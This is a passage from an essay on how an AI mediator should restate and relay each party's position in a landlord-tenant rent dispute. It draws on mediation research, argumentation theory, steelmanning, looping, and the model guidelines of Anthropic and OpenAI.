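Garcia and colleagues think other restatements contributed too, although Doreen didn't mention them. She had claimed that Sheila was suing her to get back into her life. When the mediator asked if she thought Sheila was doing it "simply to get reinvolved in your life", Doreen said, "Yes! Exactly!" The researchers hear doubt in the mediator's words "so you think" and "simply", and the mediator then asked, in a sceptical tone, how that would happen. If the researchers are right, a restatement can leave a party worse off even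 when she fully agrees with it.

The mediator also summed up each woman's story at the end. After summarizing Sheila's, she asked whether Sheila had receipts for the CD player, as though the only question left was what it had cost. She began her summary of Doreen's with "So you're saying that you're a very honest person", and when she had finished, she talked over Doreen's denial and invited Sheila to respond.

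The researchers think that "So you're saying" signals disbelief, which complicates the advice that a mediator should write "she says" to avoid vouching for a claim. But the mediator introduced Sheila's summary with similar words, "what you're telling me so far", and didn't sound sceptical. The tone and the next question probably mattered more than the phrase. An AI mediator can write "she says" to the landlord as long as it also writes "he says" to the tenant.

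Garcia and colleagues try to explain why Doreen felt the mediator was biased, but leave open whether the mediator was. They believe the mediator was trying to help Sheila, the weaker speaker, who fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a monotone, whereas Doreen was calm and fluent. If they are right, the session shows a difficulty with the whole view. A mediator who fills in what people meant where their words fell short will do more of this for whoever expresses themselves badly. That may be fair, but it can look like taking sides to the other party. The researchers suggest telling both people at the start that they may get different kinds of help, though we can't tell from one session whether this would have satisfied Doreen.

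### Who hears the guess

Much of the trouble in these sessions comes from mediators stating guesses as facts. One mediator attributed a feeling to Sheila by telling her, "It must really frustrate you." The same mediator also asked her, "Do you miss her friendship?", which didn't attribute a feeling because Sheila could have said no. A mediator can ask about interests in the same way. A mediator could ask the tenant, "Would it matter to you that repairs are quicker next time?", and she might well say no, since she may be leaving in June. If the mediator instead tells the landlord, "She wants quicker repairs," that may be false, and he could reasonably offer her a new boiler when she wanted the money.

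The mediator has to ask the person who knows the answer, as with the guess about the husband in the Italian clinic. If the mediator asks the landlord, "Could she be worried about the heating?", he will probably take it as a hint from someone who has talked to her. In the sessions Garcia recorded, both parties were present, so each heard the questions put to the other, and the person a question concerned could answer on the spot. An AI mediator that talks to each side separately has to ask the tenant first and then write to the landlord.

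An AI mediator also has less to base a guess on. Mae thinks AI is still not very good at reading subtle nonverbal cues, but a typed message doesn't contain any, so even someone who could read faces perfectly would have only the tenant's two sentences.

### The fuller version

A mediator who held this view, and was careful about it, might write to the landlord:

"Your tenant would like part of January's rent back because the boiler was out for three weeks. She may move out in June, so she might prefer to settle this before then. What do you think is fair, and would you want anything from her in return?"

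The word "because" states a connection that the tenant almost certainly intended. "She might prefer to settle this before then" is a guess about her interests, and although the mediator worded it as a guess, it would have been better to ask her. The closing question is the most useful addition because it invites the landlord to explain what he wants and attributes nothing to the tenant. "Though not all of it" is the riskiest addition because she may not have meant "some" as an upper limit on her claim.

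## The view that people may be held to what follows from their words

On the third view, once the tenant has said that the boiler was out for three weeks, she has to accept whatever follows from that, including things she never thought about, and a mediator may report those things as hers. This leaves her only partly in charge of her own position, whereas she stays in charge of it if the mediator keeps to her words or conveys what she meant by them.

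Everyone accepts some of this view, even though it sounds harsh. If the landlord replied "So it was out for more than two weeks" and she answered "I never said that", he would assume she was joking. Her statements would be of little use to him if she could stand by them and disown everything that follows from them. He also couldn't complain when she contradicted herself. Suppose she tells him that she spent all of January shivering in the flat, and later that she missed his inspection because she was abroad until the 20th. He is entitled to point out the contradiction, even though she never said that she was both at home and away.

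### Commitment stores

The philosopher Charles Hamblin put this idea simply in his book *Fallacies* (1970). Each person in a conversation has a commitment store, a running list of what they have asserted or conceded, whether or not they believe it. A tenant who says the boiler was out for three weeks is committed to that claim, even if they suspect it was only two.

Answering a question can also add to the list. Walton (1993) points out in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that someone who answers "yes" without qualification also accepts whatever the question presupposes. If a mediator asks the tenant, "When you leave in June, do you want your deposit by bank transfer?" and she types "yes", she has committed herself to leaving in June, even though she was thinking about how she would be paid.

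Hamblin's list contains only what people have made explicit. Walton, an argumentation theorist who developed the idea with Erik Krabbe, adds a "dark side" of commitments that are hidden from the other party and sometimes from the person who holds them. Others have to infer them from what the person says and does. In one of Walton's examples, a man called Smith often lectures his wife on putting family before work. During a big negotiation, he gets a message that his daughter is ill at day care, but he wants to stay in the meeting. His wife can reasonably suggest that he is more committed to his job than he admits, but this is only a presumption, and he can try to answer it.

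Walton thinks that revealing such commitments is one of the main benefits of arguing, even when the argument settles nothing. He compares it to the midwifery Socrates claimed to practise, which helped people give birth to ideas they already had. But the benefit goes mostly to the person who learns what she thinks, so it gives the mediator a better reason to discuss the commitment with the tenant than to report it to the landlord.

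Walton also designed formal games in which, if a player denies a hidden commitment, it moves to the open list as a penalty and the opponent can use it as a premise. This rule suits a contest in which each side tries to prove its case from the other's commitments, but a mediator isn't the tenant's opponent. The rule also requires a definite list of hidden commitments, which a mediator doesn't have.

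### Brandom's scorekeeping

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) contains a more ambitious version of the theory. Brandom compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score of what everyone is committed to and entitled to say. An assertion changes the score by committing the speaker to its consequences as well as to the assertion itself. Someone who says that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia is also committed to the claim that Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh, even if she would deny it. The commitments a person undertakes can therefore go well beyond the ones she acknowledges.

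There is no official scorer, and each player uses their own beliefs to work out what follows from a claim, so the landlord's record of the tenant's commitments may differ from her own. Brandom uses this difference to explain two ways of reporting what someone thinks. A de dicto report puts the claim as the speaker would put it. A de re report picks out the thing the speaker was talking about and describes it using facts the reporter accepts.

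In Brandom's example, a prosecutor says that the defence lawyer believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness. The lawyer protests that he believes only that the man who just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor, who has just presented evidence that the man is a pathological liar, can reply, "Exactly." The prosecutor's remark is false as a de dicto report, but true as a de re report if the prosecutor is right about the witness.

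Suppose the tenant's lease runs until the end of September. "She says she may move out in June" reports her position in her own terms (de dicto). "She says she may break her lease" describes the same move as the landlord understands it, and makes it sound as if she had announced a breach. But she may think the lease lets her leave early. A mediator who uses the landlord's description has taken his side on that question, probably without noticing.

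De re reports are often harmless. If the tenant calls the boiler "that thing in the hall cupboard", the mediator can call it the boiler. But a substitution doesn't commit the speaker to anything new, even if everyone accepts it. Buchanan and Schiller, in *Meaning and Responsibility*, imagine a speaker who, asked who is coming to Albuquerque, answers "The 44th President". Everyone knows he is Michelle Obama's husband. If it turned out the couple had never filed their marriage papers, the speaker would have nothing to take back.

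### How many consequences?

People's words, taken strictly, have too many consequences for anyone to accept them all. "Marfa is 529 miles from Taos" entails that the distance isn't 529.324 miles, but Buchanan and Schiller deny that an ordinary speaker is committed to that. Someone who says "I haven't eaten yet" at breakfast isn't claiming never to have eaten. Similarly, a landlord who discovers that the boiler was out for 20 days hasn't shown that the tenant lied.

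Buchanan and Schiller propose that a speaker is committed to whatever she represents herself as believing. Roughly, she represents herself as believing something when she speaks in order to give evidence that she believes it. This can include things she leaves unstated. If someone asks whether your pet Carla can lay an egg and you answer "Carla is a pug", you are responsible for the claim that pugs can't lay eggs, because your answer relies on it. An uncle who announces that none of the Beatles could read music is committed to the claim that Ringo couldn't, even if nobody present is thinking of Ringo.

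By this standard, the tenant is probably committed to thinking that a broken boiler is a reason to pay less rent, since her request makes little sense otherwise. But the standard depends on her intentions, which the mediator has to guess. Buchanan and Schiller doubt that anyone will find a general algorithm for identifying commitments. A language model isn't quite that kind of algorithm, because it guesses from context as people do, and like them it can guess wrong.

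### Giving up the premise

Even when a consequence does follow, the tenant can respond by changing her mind about what it follows from. Suppose she accepts that if she left in June, she would owe rent for the whole summer. She might then decide to stay until September, or ask the landlord to release her early. She would be inconsistent only if she kept both her plan and the lease but denied the debt. A mediator who tells the landlord "She accepts that she'll owe you the summer's rent" has decided for her that she will leave in June under the existing lease.

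Walton raises the same problem for formal dialogues, asking whether a player who is committed to one claim may withdraw it after finding that it implies another, which he rejects. Walton answers that different rules suit different kinds of conversation. In an inquiry, such as an accident investigation, people try to build only on what they have established, so that nobody has to retract anything later. In a negotiation, by contrast, a commitment is a concession, something a party gives up in the hope of getting something back.

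The tenant's message contains both kinds. "The boiler was out for three weeks" is a claim about the world, and other facts follow from it. "I'd like some of January's rent back" is closer to an opening bid, and a mediator can't deduce from a bid what else the bidder would give up. It would be odd for a mediator to stop people from taking back a bid before they have agreed to anything.

### The missing premise

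Most consequences a mediator might want to report don't follow from the party's words alone. Walton and Macagno (2019), in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, set out the usual form of the argument: someone is committed to one claim, people committed to that claim are generally committed to a second, so this person is committed to the second. They recommend asking what evidence supports the first commitment and whether the case is an exception to the general link.

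Consider the report "She is claiming that you broke your duty to repair." Suppose the lease gives the landlord a week to fix the boiler after he hears that it has failed. The full inference is:

1. The boiler was out for three weeks.
2. The landlord must repair it within a week of hearing about it.
3. He heard about it more than a week before he repaired it.
4. So he broke his duty to repair.

The first premise came from the tenant and the second from the lease, but nobody supplied the third. Perhaps she waited two weeks, hoping the boiler would come back on by itself, told the landlord on day 15, and had hot water again on day 21. In that case, everything she said is true, he did what the lease required, and she knows he did. She may still think it fair to pay less for three cold weeks. But if the mediator tells him that she is accusing him of a breach, he will look up the date of her first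 complaint and conclude that she is dishonest.

People fill in missing premises whenever they work out what someone is implying. Morency, Oswald and de Saussure, in *Explicitness, implicitness and commitment attribution*, observe that the hearer does this "at his own risk". If the landlord guessed wrong in a direct conversation, he would be responsible for the mistake. When a mediator guesses for him, he receives the conclusion without seeing that it rests on a guess.

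Using "implied" instead of "said" would help a little. Morency and colleagues argue, from invented examples, that a reporter who uses "said" presents the report as faithful, while one who uses "implied" warns the listener that they have interpreted the speaker's words and are responsible for the interpretation. "She implied that you broke your duty" is therefore more honest than "She says you broke your duty". But the landlord still can't check the interpretation without her original message, and he still feels accused.

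Disputed premises are just as common in politics. Walton describes critics who attacked the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, for proposing a vastly expanded national health-care system. They argued that real conservatives should oppose government bureaucracy where the private sector can provide a service. The proposal's defenders answered that conservatism had room for compassion. The critics had good reason to raise the inconsistency, but a mediator who reported that the foundation, being conservative, opposed government health care would have been plainly wrong.

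### Straw men

Attributing a bad inference to someone and then attacking it is a familiar fallacy. Oswald and Lewiński (2014) define a straw man as involving the misrepresentation of a position and the use of that misrepresentation to refute it. In a textbook example that Walton and Macagno discuss, a citizen wants to ban beer and wine advertisements on radio and television because they encourage teenagers to drink. An industry representative replies that you can't get people to give up drinking, which the citizen never proposed.

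Walton and Macagno treat the straw man as a misattributed commitment. A mediator who invents an accusation commits only the misattribution, because the mediator isn't trying to refute anyone. The landlord completes the fallacy when he refutes the accusation with the date of her complaint, though both he and the mediator may be acting in good faith.

To test for a straw man, Walton and Macagno would find the person's original words and see whether the attributed claim can be derived from them. If there is no text to compare, whoever made the attribution has to find some. The test is harder to apply to a long text. In 1961 the historian A. J. P. Taylor answered a hostile review by Hugh Trevor-Roper with a two-column table, setting the reviewer's versions of his views beside passages from his book. In one entry, Trevor-Roper claimed Taylor thought that western statesmen should have conceded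 all of Hitler's "modest demands". The passage beside it contained neither the word "modest" nor the advice to concede. Trevor-Roper replied that he had been summarizing a whole book, so no single quotation could match. Walton and Macagno think he had a point, although the table made him look bad. Such a table would work well for the tenant's two sentences, but after an hour of conversation a careless mediator could excuse a bad restatement by saying, as Trevor-Roper did, that it summarized the whole.

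### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof often falls on the person who has been misquoted. Walton and Macagno (2011), in *Quotations and Presumptions*, explain that people who make an ordinary assertion have to defend it if someone challenges them. But if you tell someone "Yesterday you said you would pay", that person has to show that they didn't say it. A misquotation therefore adds to another person's commitments without any argument.

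A small change in wording can change what follows from a person's words. Galileo wrote in a letter that some words in Scripture, taken literally, "look as if they differed from the truth". Lorini, who copied the letter to use against him, changed this to words "which are false in the literal meaning". In libel cases, American courts try to separate changes like this from harmless ones. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation makes it false only if the alteration materially changes the meaning. Changing "may move out" to "is leaving" would surely be a material change.

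A tenant who discovers what the mediator told the landlord can disown it by denying that she said it, explaining that she meant something else, or saying that she typed in a hurry. All of these are less convincing than saying at the time that she did not mean to imply it.

*I was only quoting*, by Boogaart, Jansen and van Leeuwen, examines another strategy, the "viewpoint defence", in which people accused of saying something objectionable attribute the words to someone else. The tenant could correctly say that the words were the mediator's, but the mediator could reply that it was only passing on her view. An AI mediator can avoid this stalemate by keeping her original message and, if she agrees, showing the landlord the relevant sentence.

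### Telling her and telling him

Walton himself advises asking a person whether she holds a suspected hidden commitment. A mediator could write to the tenant privately, "Your lease seems to run until September. What do you think would happen about the rent if you left in June?" If she hasn't thought about it, she learns something important before deciding. Or she may reply that the landlord has already agreed to let her go early, which the mediator couldn't have deduced from the lease.

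Telling the landlord that she accepts the debt relies on the same reasoning, but it makes a concession for her instead of informing her choice. The philosophical case for holding people to what follows from their words supports asking her privately much better than it supports telling the landlord. Brandom's scorekeepers may be right that she has committed herself to more than she acknowledges, but "accepts" describes what she acknowledges.

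Private questions can still be unfair. If the mediator asks the tenant only about the summer's rent, she may lower her demand. If it asks only when she reported the boiler, she may discover a legal claim and raise her demand. The mediator should be as ready to raise awkward consequences with one party as with the other, and should ask about the lease without assuming that either has read it correctly.

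The landlord may reach the same conclusion on his own. If he reads that she may move out in June and replies that this would break the lease, the mediator can tell her, "He thinks that leaving in June would break the lease." This reports his position de dicto, and she can answer it.

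## The view that a mediator should give the strongest version of a position

The tenant gave a reason for wanting some of January's rent back, but she didn't argue for it. On the fourth view, the mediator should make the argument for her, presenting her request in its strongest reasonable form. The landlord might read, "A flat with no heating is worth half the rent, so she should get back half of what she paid for those weeks." This doesn't follow from what she said, and she didn't imply it. The mediator adds it because it is a good argument and she deserves a fair hearing.

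Giving the strongest version of a person's position sounds generous, and some of its appeal comes from older ideas about being fair to people you disagree with, though most of those ideas are less demanding.

### Charity as a rule for understanding people

The principle of charity began as a rule for working out what words mean. The philosopher Neil Wilson named it in 1959, and W. V. Quine adopted it in *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has learned. Quine argued that if the linguist's dictionary translates the speakers' statements as obvious contradictions, the dictionary is probably wrong, because beyond a certain point bad translation is more likely than silliness.

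Donald Davidson thought we rely on charity even with people who speak our own language. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he describes a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands.) If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches than to have mistaken what he saw. Davidson argued that we have to be charitable in this way, because we can't work out what people mean unless we assume that they are right about most things.

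If the tenant had typed "The boiler was on for three weeks", a charitable mediator would suspect that she meant "out", since a working boiler is no reason for a refund. This reading treats her as rational, but it doesn't improve the argument she had in mind.

Even this modest charity can go too far. In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy imagined that Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man Paul is looking at has water in his martini glass and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the party's only martini out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter determined to make Paul right would decide that he meant the man in the garden. Grandy thought we should instead attribute to people the beliefs that someone in their position would naturally have, including false ones.

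The tenant might also believe that all three weeks fell in January, although the boiler failed on 20 December. A mediator who knew this could reword her claim to make it true, but the landlord would then read a claim she never made.

### From restating an opponent to improving him

The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport wanted to make debates less threatening. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), he proposed that each side state the other's position to the other's satisfaction before arguing against it, an idea he took from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a higher standard in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), where he wrote that a critic should restate a position so well that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way."

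Dennett's version invites some improvement, since the restatement should put the position in a way the opponent hadn't thought of. But the opponent hears the restatement and can reject it. If a mediator improves a tenant's argument and sends it straight to the landlord, the tenant has no chance to see it first, and only the tenant could say whether it is still their argument.

Steelmanning does not require the opponent's approval. Bloggers popularized the term in the early 2010s as the opposite of attacking a straw man. To steelman a view you reject, you build the best case you can for it, even if nobody who holds the view has ever made that case, and then try to answer it. This is a good habit for anyone who wants to know whether the view is true, because a claim can be true even if the usual arguments for it are bad.

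John Stuart Mill recommended something similar in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that people should know opposing arguments "in their most plausible and persuasive form". But he also insisted that they hear those arguments from people who believe them. A landlord who works out the strongest case for a tenant's request before refusing it does her a favour, and he knows which arguments he made up. If a mediator makes up the arguments for him, he will think they came from the tenant.

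### Why a literal relay can be unfair

Still, the tenant's message is easy to dismiss. She names no figure and doesn't explain why the landlord should pay her for three weeks without a boiler. He may reply "Sorry, these things happen" and forget about it, without considering whether he owes her money.

Relaying people's words literally is hardest on those who express themselves badly. Imagine that the flat upstairs shares the boiler, and its tenant is a solicitor who sends the mediator a page of dates, temperatures and sums. A mediator who keeps to both tenants' words will probably get the solicitor more money for an equally cold flat. Treating them alike in this way passes on an advantage that has nothing to do with the boiler. Human mediators notice this too, and the one Doreen accused of bias may have been trying to make up for Sheila's halting speech. A language model could easily write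 a solicitor's letter for everyone, so forbidding this seems perverse.

I think this is the best argument for the view, but it mostly supports helping the tenant make her own case. The mediator can fix her spelling, put events in order, and ask how cold the flat got. If she answers that she could see her breath in the kitchen, what the mediator passes on becomes much more persuasive and is still her own account. This takes more messages, and some people struggle to give reasons even when asked. They may need an adviser who is openly on their side.

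Strengthening both sides equally doesn't solve the problem. If the landlord writes well, the mediator can add little to his position, and nearly all the help goes to the tenant. If the mediator does add to both positions, each person will face a stronger case than the other one made, and may give up more than they needed to.

### Reasons the person doesn't hold

The main objection to the view is that a stronger argument may rest on premises the person rejects. Suppose a woman objects to a Sunday market on her street because she believes Sunday should be a day of rest. The mediator guesses that this reason won't move the organizers, who aren't religious, and tells them she is worried about noise and traffic. They offer to ban loudspeakers and close the road to cars. She turns the offer down because there would still be a market on Sunday, and the organizers conclude that her worry about noise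 was a pretext.

She had been honest. She may even like the bustle and would welcome the same market on a Saturday. The mediator replaced a reason she cared about with one she didn't, and the organizers then solved the wrong problem. The ideological Turing test, which checks whether a restatement could pass as written by someone who holds the view, might have caught the mistake.

The example also shows that "strongest" is ambiguous. The argument about noise is stronger for the organizers because it uses premises they accept. To the woman it is much weaker than her own argument, and she might find it insulting to hear a holy day treated as a noise problem. A mediator has to choose an audience before it can judge which argument is strongest, and in a relay the audience is usually the other party.

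Someone who favours the strongest version could reply that the mediator should use only premises the person accepts. That would rule out the argument about noise. But after two sentences from the tenant, the mediator doesn't know which premises she accepts. She may not think that heating accounts for half of what she pays for. Perhaps the flat was warm enough and she was bothered by three weeks of cold showers. If the landlord answers that he lent her two electric heaters, he has refuted the mediator's argument without addressing her actual complaint.

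### How a flattering argument can cost her money

An improved argument can also hurt someone who would happily agree with it. Suppose a tenant's January rent was £1,240, or £40 a day, and her boiler was out for 21 days that month. Her rent for those days was £840, so arguing that the flat was worth half the rent would get her £420.

The tenant hadn't told the mediator that she was hoping for £600. The landlord would have paid it, because he had been dreading a demand for the whole month's rent. After reading an argument for £420, he has no reason to offer more, and he may well start at £300. If she then asks for £600, he can point out that by her own reasoning she is owed £420, and she will seem to have raised her price during the negotiation. By making her sound more reasonable, the mediator has lost her at least £180.

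Her original request had no such ceiling, and he might have named a higher figure himself.

If she had instead been hoping for £100, the same argument might have won her an extra £320, but the landlord would have paid it because of an argument from someone he thought was neutral. The mediator can't know which of them it is helping unless it knows what each would have settled for, and if it does know, it has even less justification for inventing arguments for either.

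### What Anthropic asks of Claude

AI developers ask their models to give the best case for a position in some settings. Anthropic uses a long document about values and conduct to train its AI, Claude, and introduced the current approach in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). On political and social topics, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to "provide the best case for most viewpoints if asked to do so". It also asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus, and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Businesses that build on Claude may change some of these defaults.

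This is steelmanning on request, and it suits viewpoints that don't belong to anyone in particular. A student who asks for the best case for rent control knows what she is getting, and no campaigner is bound by the answer. The landlord wants to know what his tenant thinks, and he hasn't asked for the best case for a refund.

Askell and Carlsmith's honesty rules cover sincere assertions. A persuasive essay doesn't break them, because both sides know that it isn't a direct expression of Claude's own views. But when an AI mediator tells the landlord "She thinks the flat was worth half the rent", it is sincerely asserting something about her, and he has no way of knowing that the mediator made the argument up.

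Leaving out "she thinks" wouldn't help much. The mediator could write, "Your tenant would like some of January's rent back. A flat with no heating is worth about half the rent." Neither sentence says the argument is hers, but the landlord will assume so, because a neutral mediator would have little other reason to bring it up. Askell and Carlsmith list "misleading implicature" among the forms of deception that Claude should never use, along with selective emphasis and technically true statements.

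Claude is also meant to be calibrated, which means it shouldn't convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. This rule is about Claude's own confidence, but it still applies when Claude, as mediator, restates a tenant's "may move out" as "is leaving". Claude's only evidence is the tenant's message, which doesn't support that much certainty.

The constitution also says that Claude should interpret requests from users and from the businesses that deploy it "neither too literally nor too liberally". The phrase is about those requests, not mediation, though it reads like advice to mediators. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

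Applying this to relayed messages is an extension, though a natural one. If the tenant asks the mediator to tell the landlord that she'd like some rent back, adding a theory of what heating is worth resembles rewriting the essay's argument. But the essay's author sees the changes and can undo them, while the tenant may not see what the mediator added, and the landlord will act on it.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

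OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) lists two relevant defaults from the February 2025 version, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", both of which users could override. In the autumn 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained that writing down such defaults makes a model's behaviour easier to predict. A model asked to debate politics, for example, would otherwise have to work out each time how to reconcile staying neutral with helping the user explore ideas freely.

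The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The company reorganized the document around five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in practice, which is some reason to think that the approach to objectivity and viewpoints hasn't changed much.

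Neither default gives a mediator much reason to improve the tenant's case. Objectivity is a standard for how the model itself describes things, so the tenant doesn't have to sound objective. A perspective on an opinion spectrum, like a viewpoint in Anthropic's constitution, can be held by anyone.

In a more useful passage, which Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that substitutes the model's judgment for the person's. GPT may consider what users would want if they thought about it longer, and may help them think about it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as something they have already decided.

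OpenAI wrote this about a model's own users, so applying it to relays is again an extension. But it provides a reply to the best defence of the improved argument, which is that the tenant would surely agree with it if she saw it. She may well agree, but she hasn't done so yet. In OpenAI's example, a user might regret sending an angry email, and GPT can point this out and leave the choice to the user. An AI mediator with a good argument about heating can likewise show it to the tenant and ask whether it is what she thinks.

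## The view that the person should decide what is relayed

A mediator that shows the tenant an argument and asks whether it is hers is already following the fifth view. On this view, the mediator may infer anything, for example that she needs the money, that leaving in June would break her lease, or that a flat with no heating is worth half the rent. But it doesn't present any of this to the landlord as her position until she accepts it. Once she does, the mediator may add even a concession, because she has made it herself.

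Letting the person decide what the mediator relays fits the principle of self-determination in mediators' standards. It also means the mediator checks each guess with the one person who knows whether it is right. But this depends on the person noticing when a restatement is wrong, and experiments published in 2026 suggest that people often don't.

### Looping

Looping, which some mediators use to bring out interests, is also a technique for checking a restatement. Gary Friedman and Jack Himmelstein developed it. The Center for Understanding in Conflict's *Looping for Understanding Cheat Sheet* (2024) sets out five steps:

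1. Listen for what matters most to the person. Strong words, metaphors and a change of voice are clues.
2. Tell them what you think they meant, in your own words.
3. Ask, "Does that sound right?"
4. If it doesn't, ask what you missed and correct your version.
5. Check again.

Suppose the mediator writes to the tenant, "You'd like some of January's rent back because of the boiler, and you want this settled before you leave in June. Does that sound right?" She answers that she hasn't decided about June. The mediator corrects itself and asks what else it missed, and she says the boiler failed on 20 December. It restates her position with the new date and asks again whether it is right. The landlord never hears about the error or the omission.

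The centre says the listener should try again if the person responds with anything short of "YES! Exactly!", such as a small nod. That is good advice, but Doreen said "Yes! Exactly!" to a restatement in which researchers heard doubt. People can recognize their position in a restatement without noticing how it will sound to the other side.

Looping also gives the mediator more freedom than reflection does, since the listener is supposed to identify the feelings and intentions behind the words. The Center for Understanding in Conflict's *Looping Tip 3* encourages guessing at a feeling, on the grounds that the speaker will correct a wrong guess, "as long as you don't decide you are right". *Looping 101 for Journalists* gives an example of how far this can go. A man says that immigrants are more likely to be criminals and come to take jobs or welfare. The journalist replies that the man is worried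 about his safety and well-being if people who are violent or need financial help enter the country, and asks, "Is that right?"

He may well say yes, because he probably is worried. But the restatement is about him, and it leaves out his claim about immigrants. A journalist who printed only the worry would misreport him even if he had agreed to it, because people who accept a gentler version of what they said haven't necessarily withdrawn the original.

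Friedman and Himmelstein designed looping for people in the same room. In *Resolving Conflict Together* (2006), they rule out private meetings between the mediator and one party. They object mainly that a mediator who shuttles between the parties ends up with the fullest picture of the dispute, and can then steer both of them towards the outcome the mediator prefers. Robert Mnookin of Harvard Law School has long taught this model with Friedman, as Chan describes in *Highlights from the June Session of the Harvard Law School Program*. In *Beyond Winning*, Mnookin, Scott Peppet and Andrew Tulumello also apply looping to ordinary negotiation, where negotiators check their understanding directly with the other side.

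An AI mediator that messages the tenant and the landlord separately is the kind of go-between that Friedman and Himmelstein distrust. Checking each restatement with the person who made the original statement takes away some of the mediator's power, since it can't attribute to them something they didn't say. But it still chooses what to ask and whom to ask first.

When looping happens in a shared room, the other party has already heard whatever the speaker confirms. An AI mediator that talks with each party privately has to ask separately whether it may pass the statement on. When the tenant tells it "Yes, exactly", she has agreed that it understood her, but not that it may tell the landlord.

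### Ask, label or leave out

A mediator with an inference that the tenant hasn't confirmed can do one of three things:

- Ask her. "Would you take a discount on future rent instead?"
- Tell the landlord, but label it as the mediator's own guess. "She hasn't said whether she would take a discount. My guess is that she wouldn't, because she may move out in June."
- Leave it out, and let him ask if he wants to know.

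If the tenant is available, it is nearly always best for the mediator to ask her. A labelled guess might be useful when she isn't answering and the landlord is about to waste an evening working out a discount she won't want. The label has to make clear whose guess it is. Cautious wording such as "She might prefer a cash payment" isn't enough, because the landlord can't tell whether she said something hesitant or the mediator made it up. The label should also give the reason for the guess so that he can judge it himself.

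Even a clearly labelled guess can harm the person it describes. If the mediator writes, "She hasn't named a figure, but my guess is that she'd accept £300", the landlord will offer £300. He has good reason to trust the guess of someone who has been talking to her, and the label doesn't make the number any less useful to him. So a mediator should probably include labelled guesses only when they would do her little harm if he believed them, and leave out guesses about her motives, the lowest figure she would accept and what she would concede.

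### Permission to pass on what she said in private

The tenant can agree that a statement is accurate and still not want the landlord to see it. The Model Standards of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution require consent for anything a mediator conveys "directly or indirectly", which can include a guess labelled as one. If the tenant has told the mediator privately that she has a job offer in another city, "My guess is that she'll leave in June" reveals what she said.

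The mediation rules of SCC (2025), the arbitration institute in Stockholm, likewise require the mediator to get the party's authorization before disclosing anything from separate discussions. The United Nations' model law on commercial mediation, which UNCITRAL (2018) drafted for countries to adopt, has the opposite default. Under its Article 9, which the Civil Mediation Council (2021) quotes in a consultation response, a mediator who receives information from one party "may disclose the substance of that information to any other party" unless the party who gave it asks for confidentiality.

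Letting a mediator relay anything it hasn't been asked to keep private may suit two companies whose lawyers know the rule and can request confidentiality when they need it. A tenant typing on her phone probably doesn't know the rule. An AI mediator can quickly ask her, "May I tell your landlord this?", so it has little reason to treat her silence as permission.

### An AI arbitrator that has its summaries checked

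The American Arbitration Association, a large dispute-resolution body, already asks parties to check what an AI system has understood. Its announcement of 3 November 2025, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, introduced a system for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. Both parties have to opt in. The announcement describes them as "the first level of human oversight".

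According to the association's page on its *AI Arbitrator*, each party first submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarizes these, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries. The system then writes a longer account of the case, with the claims, each side's position, the key issues and a timeline, and the parties can comment on it. They see nothing more until the end. The system analyses the key issues and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews both, makes changes and issues the final decision.

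An arbitrator decides who wins, so much of this doesn't carry over to mediation. But a mediator could still let the parties check what its summary says about them before anyone relies on it, without giving them a veto over what it concludes. For example, the tenant would approve "She says the boiler was out for three weeks", but she couldn't stop the mediator from privately doubting her claim.

Checking the summary is easier in arbitration. A construction firm compares it with a document the firm wrote carefully, probably with a lawyer's help. The tenant has only two quick sentences to compare it with, and her position may change as she talks, so a summary she approved on Monday can be wrong by Thursday. If a party to an arbitration misses an error, the human arbitrator can also go back to the original submissions, whereas the landlord may never see the tenant's original message.

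The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. These figures measure efficiency, and they would improve if parties approved every summary without reading it.

### The Habermas Machine

In the best-known experiment with AI mediation, people also responded to a draft. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they call the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain, usually of five people, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and the machine drafted statements meant to express the group's common ground. The participants ranked the drafts and privately wrote critiques of the top-ranked one. The machine then wrote revised statements. The participants ranked these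 too, then chose between the top-ranked original and the top-ranked revision.

The machine consists of two language models. A generative model reads the opinions and writes many candidate statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later review of the system by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), gives 32 as an example of how many. A personalized reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote. The machine then combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows people the winner.

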